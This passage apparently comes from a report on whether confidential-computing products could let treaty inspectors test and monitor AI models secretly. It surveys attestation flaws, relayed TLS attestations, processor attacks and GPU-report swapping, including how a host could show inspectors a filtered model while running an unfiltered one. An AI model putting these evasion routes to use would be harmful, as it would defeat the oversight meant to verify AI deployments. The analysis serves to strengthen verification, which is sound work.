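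Inside the service, an attestation service checks each worker, a machine that runs a model, and gives approved workers the secrets they need to read prompts. The proxy exchanges encryption secrets through the same attestation service, according to Edgeless Systems. The proxy encrypts each prompt on the user's side, and only the enclave can decrypt it. An administrator sets a manifest that defines which software is approved, much as in Contrast.

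Code inside an enclave can still send data out. An inference server might write prompts to an ordinary log file, for example, by accident or on purpose. Privatemode therefore also sandboxes the AI code to prevent such leaks. Under a treaty, the host would have written the inference server, so only the sandbox would protect the inspectors' questions from the host's code. Inspectors would have to examine the sandbox much more closely than a commercial user does.

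This design suits secret testing, because a host that can't read the prompts can't easily turn on a safety filter just for a test. It has to guess which requests are tests from their timing, size or network address. Inspectors could make guessing harder by sending their prompts through the same routes as ordinary users.

An auditor could collect the same certificates as any user by running the proxy themselves. The certificates identify the software and hardware that served the model, but don't record how people used it. Neither Edgeless Systems nor the cloud provider can read the prompts, so neither could give inspectors a record of them. If an agreement restricted what people may ask a model, a monitor would have to run inside the enclave.

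The attestation service has to stay online for new workers to join. Edgeless Systems originally hosted Privatemode on Microsoft's Azure, among other providers. In March, Edgeless Systems (2026) announced that customers could also deploy it on European clouds and their own infrastructure, so a state could run the whole system without Edgeless Systems or Microsoft. The code is open source. In the same announcement, the company said it had added support for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and for models spread across several GPUs, such as Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese model.

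### Opaque's policies and records

Opaque may no longer be available as a supplier. In October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* that the AI developer Anthropic had bought the company. *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (三村, 2026) described the deal somewhat differently, saying that Anthropic took in Opaque's team and that Opaque is moving to close its business. Anthropic wants to use the technology to secure the work of AI agents, according to LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026). Opaque's designs are still relevant, partly because it published some of them as open specifications.

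Several organizations can use OPAQUE's platform to analyze their combined data. The participants supply encrypted data, an enclave runs an approved analysis, and the platform enforces rules on who may use which data. OPAQUE offered the platform on Azure's marketplace for analytics, machine learning and agent workflows. Two states could use the same approach to learn whether their combined stock of AI chips exceeds an agreed cap without disclosing either inventory. The enclave would add the reported numbers correctly, but it could not detect chips that a state had left out of its inventory.

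Opaque's newer work concerns AI agents, which act by calling tools such as a database or a payment system. Its Confidential MCP software checks each tool call against a policy, inside an enclave. Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0 Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity* describes the result as a receipt that an auditor or regulator can check without trusting Opaque or the operator.

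The format for such records is a specification called TRACE. Its published example is a record for an agent that processes payments. It contains, among other things:

- the model's name and version, with a hash of its weights;
- the type of processor and the workload's measurement;
- a hash of the policy, and whether the software was enforcing it;
- a hash of the agent's tool calls, of which there were three;
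- a verifier's verdict on the attestation;
- a link to a public registry that accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones.

This record is the closest thing these three firms offer to what a treaty inspector would want. It uses hashes to link specific weights to a specific policy and type of chip, so the host doesn't have to hand over its model. For tool calls, the inspector learns only how many there were unless the host later discloses them, in which case the inspector can hash them and check whether they match.

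Inspectors would need to understand the record's limits. The hash of the weights is only as reliable as the software that computed it, so the problem of unmeasured inputs applies here too. The auditor must either trust the verifier named in the record or repeat its checks, and the example's link for repeating them leads to an AMD server. The registry would also have to stay available for as long as anyone might want to look up an old entry, unless the inspectors kept their own copy.

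TRACE is still at version 0.1, and its developers warn of breaking changes. But its future no longer depends only on Opaque, because the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took over its governance in August. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi had helped develop it.

Opaque had also bought cryptographic technology from that institute in May (SiliconANGLE, *Opaque buys post-quantum cryptographic AI tech from Abu Dhabi’s TII*, 2026). The technology includes two methods for training models on confidential data, both of which can protect the data without a trusted chip.

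The first is multiparty computation. Each party splits its number into random-looking shares. To add x and y, for example, the parties write

x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂ (mod p),

where p is a large agreed number. One computer receives x₁ and y₁ and the other receives x₂ and y₂. Each adds its two shares, and combining the results gives x + y, though neither computer has seen x or y. Multiplication requires the computers to exchange messages, and training a neural network involves an enormous number of multiplications. The second method, fully homomorphic encryption, lets one computer calculate directly on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer.

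Both methods could appeal to a state that doesn't trust American chip makers, but they are far slower than ordinary computation. They are also better at hiding data than at proving which program ran, and such proof requires further cryptography. The purchase also included encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. This could matter for a treaty archive, because an inspector may need to rely on a signature many years after a chip produced it.

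### The slowdown from confidential GPUs

The enclaves in these products rely on hardware encryption, which has much lower overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It compares the same workloads with protection on and off, on a single Intel TDX machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

| Task | Model | GPUs | Slowdown |
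|---|---|---|---|
| Answering prompts, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 | about 1.5% |
| Answering prompts, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | about 3% |
| Same, but with short answers | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | about 14% |
| Answering prompts, tuned software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | under 1% |
| Answering prompts, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 1 | 34–39% |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | dense model, 41 billion parameters | 8 | 13% |
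| Training with 8-bit numbers | same dense model | 8 | 24% |
| Training | mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 8 | 11% |

The slowdown is lost throughput when answering prompts and extra time per step when training. Nearly all of it comes from moving commands and data in and out of the GPU, and the calculations there hardly slow down.

Every job that the CPU sends to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, because the command channel is encrypted. In one test, a common serving program sent about 185 jobs for each step of text generation, which predicts a delay of

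185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms per step.

Asad and Grunseid measured a delay of 2.28 ms, added to a step that took 4.51 ms without protection. Engineers can remove most of this delay by bundling jobs together, but they can't do the same for the delay from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Protection therefore slows training more, because the GPUs must constantly exchange results.

Protection also slows model loading. Data reached the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection on and 51.6 with it off. This helps explain a much worse result reported earlier in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), which found throughput 45–70% higher without protection when models were repeatedly swapped in and out of one H100's memory. An inspectorate that tested many models in turn on one machine would face this delay at every change of model.

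NVIDIA also disables detailed GPU profiling in confidential mode to keep protected data from leaking through the profiler. Inspectors would therefore need a way to tell training from inference that doesn't rely on watching a GPU's internal activity.

None of the three firms' announcements describes a large training run. Fortanix lists training and fine-tuning among Armet AI's uses but doesn't say how large a model or cluster it has handled. NVIDIA validated the Fortanix setup for inference on eight-GPU machines. Privatemode only serves models that are already trained. Opaque bought its training technology five months before Anthropic took over its team. The independent benchmarks are also small. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) covers two models on a single GPU, and the training results above come from one machine.

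A treaty would mostly concern training on thousands of chips. If the 13% slowdown held on a cluster of 100,000 chips, the owner would lose the work of about 11,500 of them, worth about $345 million at $30,000 each. A government might accept that loss for an agreement. But Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slowdown across many machines, which could be much larger.

Confidential training would be harder on large clusters. These normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards move data straight between GPUs in different machines. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the CPU at both ends, over the slow encrypted path. A new standard called TDISP would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly within the protected boundary, but it needs hardware and drivers that were not yet available for the machine used in the tests. The strongest use of key release,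 control over weights that have never left an enclave, therefore depends on large-scale confidential training, which these products have not been shown to support. A secret test of a finished model needs only a machine or two.

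## Flaws found in the firms' own software

Key release and secret testing work only if the enclave that receives the data is the one that passed the check. In 2026 researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that several products, including Contrast, could let a client check one machine while connected to another.

### Why an attested key does not secure a connection

These products send attestations over TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which two computers agree on encryption keys and the server proves its identity. In attested TLS, the server also sends an attestation, often during the handshake, so the client can refuse the connection before sending any data.

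The chip signs a short value that the enclave's software puts in one field of the report. Designers use that field for channel binding, which ties the report to the client's connection, and the strength of the binding depends on the value they choose. Including a random number from the client lets the client confirm that the report is fresh, but anyone between the client and the server can forward that number to a genuine enclave and return its report. Some designers therefore add the server's public key, so the client can check that the server holds the matching private key, which should never leave the enclave.

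However, that private key only signs the handshake. The two computers encrypt the data with other keys, which they create afresh for each connection. In the current version of TLS, the client picks a secret number x and sends gˣ, and the server picks y and sends gʸ. Both can then compute gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper who sees only gˣ and gʸ can't. The computers derive the encryption keys from gˣʸ and a running hash of the handshake messages. But an attacker with a copy of the enclave's signing key can complete a handshake using their own y. The enclave's report still matches the signing key, so the client accepts the connection, and the attacker can read everything the client sends.

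The victim may never notice the attack, because the attacker can forward each request to the genuine service and return the genuine answer, as Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. In a treaty inspection, the attacker would be the host, which could read the inspectors' secret questions or have a less capable model answer them while the inspectors held a valid attestation for the declared model.

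### What the formal analysis proved

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analyzes seven values that a designer might put in the signed field: the client's random number for TLS, a separate random number for the attestation, a value computed from the client's first message, the server's public key, and three combinations of these. Contrast used the attestation random number together with the public key.

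The researchers used ProVerif, a program that analyzes protocols automatically. The user describes the protocol's messages and the property it should have. ProVerif then searches for either a proof that the property holds or a way to break it, assuming an attacker who can intercept, alter and invent messages in any number of sessions. It treats encryption and hashing as perfect, so the attacks it finds come from the protocol's design.

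The property here is that one piece of evidence should fit only one connection. Suppose the client accepts evidence e on a connection with secret s, and the enclave issued e on a connection with secret t. Then the protocol should guarantee that

client accepts (e, s) and enclave issues (e, t) ⇒ s = t.

*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) defines three levels of binding, each to a different secret. The first is to gˣʸ, the second to a key that encrypts part of the handshake, and the third to a key that encrypts the client's data. Each level implies the ones below it, and only the third protects what the client sends after the handshake.

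All seven choices failed. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* reports that Contrast and three similar systems did not reach even the first level, and the vendor of one of those systems accepts the finding in that document. Other participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes TLS, reproduced the results, some with their own models.

The underlying problem is that the server produces its attestation before the keys for the client's data exist, because those keys depend on the server's entire side of the handshake. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, when the enclave can include a value derived from the finished connection. An attacker in the middle would have separate connections to the client and the enclave, with different secrets, so the client would see that the values didn't match. The enclave can also repeat this check without opening a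 new connection, which would be useful to an inspectorate that monitors a machine for months.

Gu and colleagues built another remedy, which requires no changes to existing applications. The attestation covers the origin of the server's gʸ, and the client withholds its data until the check succeeds. They tested it on a processor from Hygon, a Chinese chip maker, so a Chinese inspectorate could study the problem without relying on American hardware.

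Even with a perfect binding, the host's own application could still forward the questions after decrypting them. Privatemode's sandbox is meant to prevent this kind of leak.

### How a host could obtain the key

The attack on Contrast's type of binding requires a copy of the enclave's private key. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw in Cocos AI, lists three ways to get one: physical access to the server, attacks that exploit how processors run ahead of a program, and side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet add that a bug in the code might leak the key, or that someone outside the enclave might have supplied it.

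A key can also be easy to guess. Some AMD processors could report success while returning numbers that were not random enough, and software may use such numbers to generate its keys. The signed report would still be valid, because the chip signs the value it receives without checking how the software generated the key.

Experts disagree about how serious this is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) rates designs as robust if they bind the server's certificate and as weak only if they bind a random number alone. Flashbots' *Moving away from aTLS*, by a team that uses the technique, goes further and calls relay attacks impossible. These views are reasonable if nobody can extract the key, and *TEE Anchor* explicitly assumes that the machines belong to a trustworthy organization where physical attacks are infeasible. But a treaty host owns the machines and may want to cheat, so the more pessimistic analysis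 fits better. If the host's own application can read the key, the host could extract it without a laboratory by writing the application to send it out.

In a related attack, called diversion, the attacker redirects a connection to a compromised machine of its own. This can be any machine in the world whose attestation key the attacker has extracted, according to IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026). One form of the problem arises because the measurement doesn't include the server's hostname, so a client can end up connected to a different data center, according to slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference.

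Contrast's optional list of permitted chips would make diversion harder, because the attacker would need a key from a listed chip. *TEE Anchor* proposes a broader defense, in which an organization vouches for its machines. This would help a hospital choosing a cloud provider but not an inspector, because the organization under inspection would be vouching for itself. An inspectorate could instead vouch for the machines after seeing and sealing them.

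### Which advisories cover Contrast

CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, names only Cocos AI, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, the same as Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in widely used TLS software. The press treated the cases as one, with SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) mentioning the CVE number in connection with Contrast and Meta's WhatsApp service.

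Edgeless Systems published its own advisory on July 29, 2026. Sardar and colleagues give its severity score as 7.4, which counts as high. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-100835 and rates it critical. The title implies that version 1.16.0 contains the fix. Contrast and the affected versions of Cocos AI bound the same two values, so an attacker presumably needs a copy of the private key in both cases.

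Sardar and colleagues dispute that the fix is sufficient, and wrote in September that both Contrast and Meta's system remained vulnerable. The disagreement may arise because Edgeless Systems made the attack harder but still attests during the handshake, which the researchers oppose in any form. An inspectorate would need to resolve this before using Contrast, ideally by having someone analyze the current version in ProVerif.

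Edgeless Systems was also fairly slow to publish its advisory, which came more than three months after Sardar (2026) named Contrast as vulnerable in a talk on April 16. The Confidential Computing Consortium's demonstration project had the same flaw, and its maintainers archived the code in July. Privasys, another vendor, published its first advisories and a day later switched to attesting after the handshake. *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic, describes how Cocos AI redesigned its protocol to reach the second level of binding. According to the Dresden researchers, that is the highest level that attestation during the handshake can achieve.

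### Anjuna's reply

Anjuna responded in August with *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026), which accepts the finding but argues that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol and left both the hardware and remote attestation intact. This is correct, since the enclaves in these attacks produce genuine evidence and the research assumes that the chip maker is trustworthy. But an inspector has to use attestation through some protocol, and a flaw in that protocol can leave the inspector with a genuine report from the wrong machine, which is of little use.

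Van Lare, who is Anjuna's vice president of engineering, says that the company's approach avoids the problem by attesting before any connection exists:

1. A verifier checks each enclave's evidence.
2. Enclaves that pass receive a shared secret.
3. The enclaves use the secret to open a private connection with each other.

An impostor can't join the connection because it doesn't have the secret. This would stop an attacker who only relays messages. It would be less effective against an attacker who can extract keys, because the secret still has to reach the enclave, presumably encrypted with a key that the attestation covers. A host that copied that key could decrypt the secret, and a host that had extracted a chip's attestation key could pass the attestation step with its own machine. If Anjuna's enclaves reuse the secret for many connections, it could also be a more valuable target than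 the key for a single connection.

Van Lare's post cites no independent analysis of Anjuna's design. It presents the design as an extension of Sardar's advice, but Sardar recommends attesting after the handshake, and Anjuna attests before it. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet report that attestation before the handshake is itself vulnerable to diversion and the replay of old evidence. Anjuna's extra step may prevent these attacks, but a blog post can't establish that. The company could publish a description of the protocol precise enough for others to model without releasing the rest of its source code.

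Other forms of key release depend on similar assumptions. Opaque's Weight Custody Manifest, for example, fails if the host obtains the private half of the transport key.

### Contrast's other flaws

Edgeless Systems or the vulnerability databases have published entries for at least eleven flaws in Contrast, including the relay flaw. Corgea's *github.com/edgelesssys/contrast* shows 18 entries, but it lists nine flaws twice each and omits the relay flaw and the most severe one. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Edgelesssys/Contrast package* describes seven of the flaws in more detail. The table gives each flaw's severity score and what it could mean in an inspection.

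| Flaw | Year | Score | What it could allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies miss some image substitutions | 2026 | 9.0–10.0 | The host runs a container that the policy should reject |
| Malicious code in hardware tables | 2026 | 8.4 | The host runs its own code inside the CVM |
| Faulty check on copied files | 2026 | 8.1 | The host overwrites files inside the CVM |
| Relayed attestations | 2026 | 7.4 | A different machine answers the inspector |
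| Secrets written to ordinary logs (two entries) | 2025 | 7.3 | The host reads the workload's secrets |
| Weak check when a Coordinator recovers | 2025 | 7.1 | An attacker impersonates the Coordinator |
| Unsafe storage volumes | 2025 | 5.7 | The host reads data that the workload saves |
| Malformed encrypted text causes an error | 2026 | 4.3 | A request to the Coordinator fails |
| Loose matching of download addresses | 2026 | 3.7 | An outsider obtains download credentials |
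| Host data appears in some container folders | 2025 | 3.5 | The host inserts files of its choice |

Several of these flaws affect what an inspector would rely on. For example, a policy that misses image substitutions undermines the claim that the approved software is running. Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems found that flaw, and Songbo Bu and Sardar found it independently. It came to light only in August 2026, so inspectors who had approved policies earlier would need to regenerate them with a corrected version.

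The hardware-table flaw resembles the one that Trail of Bits found in Meta's service. Contrast explicitly assumes that the host may be hostile, yet such a host could embed any code in these tables, and Linux would run it inside the CVM. Buying a specialist product would therefore not have spared Meta this problem.

The scores don't always match how much a flaw would matter under a treaty. The flaw with the lowest score lets the host place files in certain folders inside a container. This is a nuisance for most customers, but if the inference server read its settings from such a folder, the host could insert the line "filter = off". The logging flaw scores more than twice as high, but it might matter less to an inspector if the only secrets exposed were the host's own.

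Edgeless Systems has also repeated some mistakes. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-36636* (2025), it fixed the logging flaw in version 1.8.1 but didn't copy the fix to the main branch of its code, so the flaw returned in version 1.9.0. MarbleRun had a recovery flaw with the same title as Contrast's, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for github.com/edgelesssys/marblerun in go*. That page lists two other advisories for MarbleRun, one of them critical.

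Constellation had a binding flaw three years before the one in Contrast. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Edgelesssys/Constellation/V2 package* explains that Constellation tied the key for an attested connection to a machine's security module but not to the measurements of the software on that machine. A privileged insider at the cloud provider could have used this to add their own machine to the cluster. The details differ from the 2026 Contrast flaw, but in both cases the software tied genuine evidence to the wrong thing.

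### What audits and certifications test

Audits can miss flaws like these. Besides Trail of Bits, Meta hired NCC Group (2025), which spent 115 person-days on the WhatsApp service and included attested TLS in its review. Sardar and colleagues still consider the system vulnerable. Sardar notes that Trail of Bits did not use formal methods, the kind of mathematical analysis ProVerif performs. An auditor who reads code can find an unchecked variable, but may not think of every way an attacker could combine messages from different sessions.

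Security vendors often advertise two certifications, and neither would fill this gap. FIPS 140 is a US and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and handle keys. An accredited laboratory checks that a particular version of a module implements approved algorithms correctly, protects its keys and tests itself. At the higher levels, the module must also resist physical tampering. The certificate does not cover the product around the module. A system whose cryptography passed every test could still have the relay flaw, because the ProVerif analysis that found the flaw assumed perfect cryptography.

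For a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls, such as who can access its systems and how it approves software changes. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The auditor does not search the product for vulnerabilities or assess whether it would withstand a hostile government.

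These documents could still help an inspectorate with narrower questions. If inspectors encrypted their test questions with a key stored in a Fortanix hardware security module, a FIPS certificate for that exact model and firmware would be good evidence about how the key is stored, but it would not show whether Fortanix's software releases the key only to the right enclave. A SOC 2 report would be relevant if Fortanix ran the service for the inspectors, but much less so if the inspectors ran their own copy.

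### What a count of published flaws shows

Contrast's list of flaws might suggest that Edgeless Systems writes worse software than its competitors. But the number of published flaws depends on more than the quality of the code. If a product contains F flaws, people find a share p of them, and the firm publishes a share q of those, the public count is

N = F × p × q.

Counts of published flaws can make a closed product look safer than an open one that has fewer flaws. For example, if an open product has 20 flaws, and people find half of them and the firm publishes all of those, the public count is ten. If a closed product has 40 flaws, and people find a quarter of them and the firm publishes a tenth of those, the public count is one.

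Contrast probably has a high p and a high q. Its code is open, academic researchers have studied its protocol, and one of the company's own engineers found its most severe flaw. Sardar and colleagues warn against treating the vendors they name as less secure than others, and think that closed products are most likely more vulnerable because outsiders can't easily review them. That judgment is plausible, but it isn't based on measurement. A closed firm might have a small F because it employs good engineers and pays for thorough private audits.

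Sardar and colleagues list no advisories for Fortanix, Anjuna or Opaque. This is almost no evidence about the three firms' security, because the researchers analyzed the implementations they knew of and asked readers to tell them about others. Anjuna has disclosed bugs that could make Seaglass run a different container from the one it had measured, a failure of the same kind as Contrast's missed image substitutions. A fair comparison would require the same team to examine all four firms' products for the same length of time, with access to the source code.

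Severity scores are also hard to compare across different parts of a system. Sardar and colleagues compare Cocos AI's score of 7.5 with scores of 5.9 or less for several attacks on processors, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But two of the physical attacks in their comparison have no CVE and therefore no score, though they would matter a great deal in a treaty.

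How a firm handles its flaws is more informative than how many it has published. Edgeless Systems publishes serious flaws, including ones its own staff find, which counts in its favor. But the lost fix, the recovery flaw in two products and the delay over the relay attack would worry an inspectorate that depended on prompt and permanent repairs. An inspectorate could ask the other three firms for the full reports of past audits, the history of security fixes and the terms of any bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. It should also ask whether those terms let researchers test attacks by the machine's owner, because many programs might exclude such attacks.

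Public disclosure also depends on the people who find flaws choosing to report them. A state that planned to cheat might invest heavily in finding flaws and would keep them secret. Inspectors could tell from the launch measurement which version of Contrast a machine was running and reject old versions. But when someone disclosed a new flaw, the inspectors would also have to reconsider every attestation they had accepted from the affected versions, possibly going back years.

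## Attacks on the processors the firms depend on

Each of the four firms' products depends on at least one of the protections in this table. Edgeless Systems can correct a mistake in Contrast by releasing a new version, but none of the firms can correct a mistake in a processor.

| Product | Protection it relies on |
|---|---|
| Anjuna's Seaglass, on a customer's own servers | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX |
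| Edgeless Systems' MarbleRun and EGo | Intel SGX |
| Edgeless Systems' Privatemode | A confidential virtual machine (CVM) and NVIDIA confidential computing |
| Fortanix's Armet AI | A CVM and NVIDIA confidential computing |
| Opaque's platform | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Opaque's Weight Custody Manifest | An AMD or Intel CVM, plus NVIDIA confidential computing if the model's developer requires it |

Since September 2025, researchers have defeated all three CPU protections. They have also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running the work outside any enclave. A host could carry out some of these attacks with software alone, while others require opening the server.

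### Attacks through the host's software

Six attacks published in 2026 defeat AMD's SEV-SNP without physical access. The attacker has to control the hypervisor, as a treaty host normally would. Fabricked and Mior also require control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. The researchers give no prices for the attacks, presumably because a host already owns nearly everything it needs.

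- StackWarp (January) let a host run code inside a CVM and reconstruct a private key, though AMD had offered server patches since July 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *New ‘StackWarp’ Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors*.
- Fabricked (April) let a host read and change a CVM's memory and forge attestation reports, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* says that AMD has patched three generations of server chips.
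- BreakFAST (May) also let a host forge reports, and its discoverers, in XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026), refer users to an AMD advisory for patches.
- Staleus (June) gave a host read and write access to a CVM that had passed attestation, and AMD had sent fixes for its main server chips to manufacturers by mid-December 2025.
- Mior (November) let a host change a CVM's memory and forge reports, and AMD planned to send server makers the last part of the fix in December, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).
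- Skyfall (November) let a host read secrets such as a disk-encryption key, and AMD followed an August update with plans for another in November.

AMD and the researchers disagree about how hard some of these attacks are. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* gives Staleus a severity score of 4.0 out of 10 and says a practical attack needs precise timing, while XCA's *Staleus* (2026) reports that the attack worked every time. The disagreement hardly matters for a treaty, because a host attacking its own machine can keep trying in private until it succeeds.

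The six attacks give an inspectorate some reason to accept only Intel machines, since none of them forged an Intel report and Staleus exploits a part that Intel's design lacks. But the concentration on AMD partly reflects where one group has been looking, because researchers at ETH Zurich found Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior, and helped find Skyfall. The BreakFAST researchers say that nobody has fully studied whether Intel's chips have a similar weakness. Intel has also had a software-only leak. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) acknowledges that a malicious host may be able to infer data from a CVM, and advises developers to write programs that prevent this.

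### Attacks that need access to the machine

The other four attacks require a few minutes with the server, to fit a small device, as well as control of its software.

- WireTap (September 2025) extracted a signing key from an Intel SGX server in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment, and Intel treats such attacks as out of scope, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.
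- Battering RAM (September 2025) used a $50 device to corrupt or replay the encrypted memory of SGX and SEV-SNP machines, and in AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) the company says it plans no fix.
- TEE.fail (October 2025) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines for under $1,000, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail*, and Intel told them that it could not repair the memory encryption of existing chips with an update.
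- DDRop (September 2026) used $159 of parts to forge Intel TDX reports and interfere with AMD CVMs, according to De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, by exploiting a gap in the memory encryption that probably needs new hardware to close.

WireTap and Battering RAM work only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. In September 2025, an inspectorate could have avoided both attacks by excluding those machines, but about a month later TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers.

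Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. A government could easily afford that, so the lower prices make little difference to what a state can do. They matter more for companies, because an AI developer that wanted to evade a treaty could now forge its attestations without its government's help, and possibly without its government knowing.

### Why a forged report does more damage than a leak

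Suppose inspectors think, before seeing any attestation, that a host is cheating with probability c. An honest host always produces a valid report, and a cheating host manages to produce one with probability f. After a valid report, the probability that the host is cheating is

cf / (cf + 1 − c).

If c is 10% and cheats succeed 1% of the time, a valid report lowers the probability of cheating to about 0.1%. If cheats always succeed, the probability stays at 10%.

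Most leaks don't change f. If a host reads the inspectors' secret questions, it can spoil the test that uses them, but the inspectors can write new questions once they discover the leak. Forgery affects every rule the inspectors check by attestation, and they may never discover the forgery.

The attacks raise f in different ways. The Mior tests gave a malicious CVM the measurement of a harmless one, so the chip signed a false description of what was running. Fabricked, BreakFAST and DDRop can also make one workload pass as another. WireTap and TEE.fail went further and took the signing key, which lets a host do without an enclave. TEE.fail signed a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest level of trust. A stolen key also keeps working after the host has removed the device, and the host could take the key from a machine it never declared.

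Staleus and StackWarp leave the attestation report correct but let the host interfere with the workload afterward. To an inspector, this looks much the same as the unmeasured "filter = off" setting.

Forgery also defeats key release, because the key service will release its secrets to a host whose forged report meets the policy. The host can then decrypt the inspectors' test questions.

### A GPU report from another computer

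Chuang and colleagues defeated NVIDIA's attestation without breaking its hardware, by presenting a GPU report from a different computer as if it came from their own. They had already forged the CPU's report, so they passed both checks while running two applications without any protection, one of them a front end for a language model.

This works because a GPU's report doesn't identify the model or the training code. Inspectors infer what the GPU is doing from the measurement of the CVM that controls it. If nothing ties the GPU's report to the CVM's, the inference fails.

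A host could declare that eight GPUs are running an approved model behind a filter, but run the model without the filter on eight other GPUs and answer the inspectors' challenges with reports from a genuine set elsewhere in the building. A fresh random challenge doesn't prevent this, because the genuine GPUs can sign it. Those GPUs could even be training a forbidden model, and their reports would look the same.

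Inspectors could reject any GPU identity that appears in two places at once. That would stop a host from passing off one GPU's reports as those of a hundred, but it wouldn't show what each GPU was doing. Fortanix's composite attestation would catch a host that only swapped GPU reports. But a host that can forge the CPU's evidence can also forge the reference to the GPU in that evidence, so the GPU evidence is only as trustworthy as the CPU's.

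### Who guards the machines

AMD and Intel do not promise to stop physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no response to TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's earlier position. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks and that none of the three companies makes the exclusion prominent.

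AMD doesn't apply the rule rigidly. In December 2025 it began releasing fixes for another flaw that required physical access, and AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes them as an extra layer of defense. But the fixes were voluntary, and AMD could choose not to fix a similar flaw in the future.

The exclusion is defensible in a large commercial cloud. *Physical integrity*, written by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes Google's data centers as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An outsider can't walk in and fit a device to a server. An insider might, but would need equipment, access and probably accomplices, any of whom could expose the plan. The cloud provider also has a strong reason to prevent such attacks, because one exposed theft could drive away its customers.

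Under a treaty, the guards work for the party being checked, so they would keep out the inspectors and admit the technician with the device. A state has no customers to lose, and it can choose staff it trusts and punish those who talk. A whistleblower could still expose the attack, which is one reason Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs among their layers of verification. But this is much less likely than at a company, where employees can resign and call a newspaper.

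*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* quotes a security specialist with more than thirty years' experience, named only as Moore, who was surprised that the chip makers would call physical access "out of scope when it's the entire point." This criticism is fair when applied to a treaty, but not to a hospital that rents a server from Google and worries mainly about a remote intruder or a careless administrator.

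Some blockchain networks that let strangers contribute servers have already faced a version of this problem. They used attestation so that they wouldn't have to trust the servers' owners. WireTap's researchers joined one network's test version with a forged attestation and received the secret that protects its data. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either added some control over who could join, beyond a valid attestation, or already had one. These networks had money at stake and wanted attestation to be enough, so their responses are better evidence of its limits than the chip makers' disclaimers.

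### Patching and revocation

Software attacks do fall within AMD's threat model, and the company patches them. For a patch to restore trust, inspectors must be able to tell a patched machine from one that only claims to be patched. AMD tries to ensure this by deriving the attestation key from both a secret seed in the chip and the firmware's version number. In simplified form, the chip starts from the seed s₂₅₅ and hashes it repeatedly,

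sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ),

and gives firmware of version v only the value sᵥ. Nobody can feasibly run H backwards, so old firmware can't compute the value for a newer version. A host that breaks version 8 can't sign a report that claims version 9. If inspectors accept only version 9, the host has to install the patch or fail the check.

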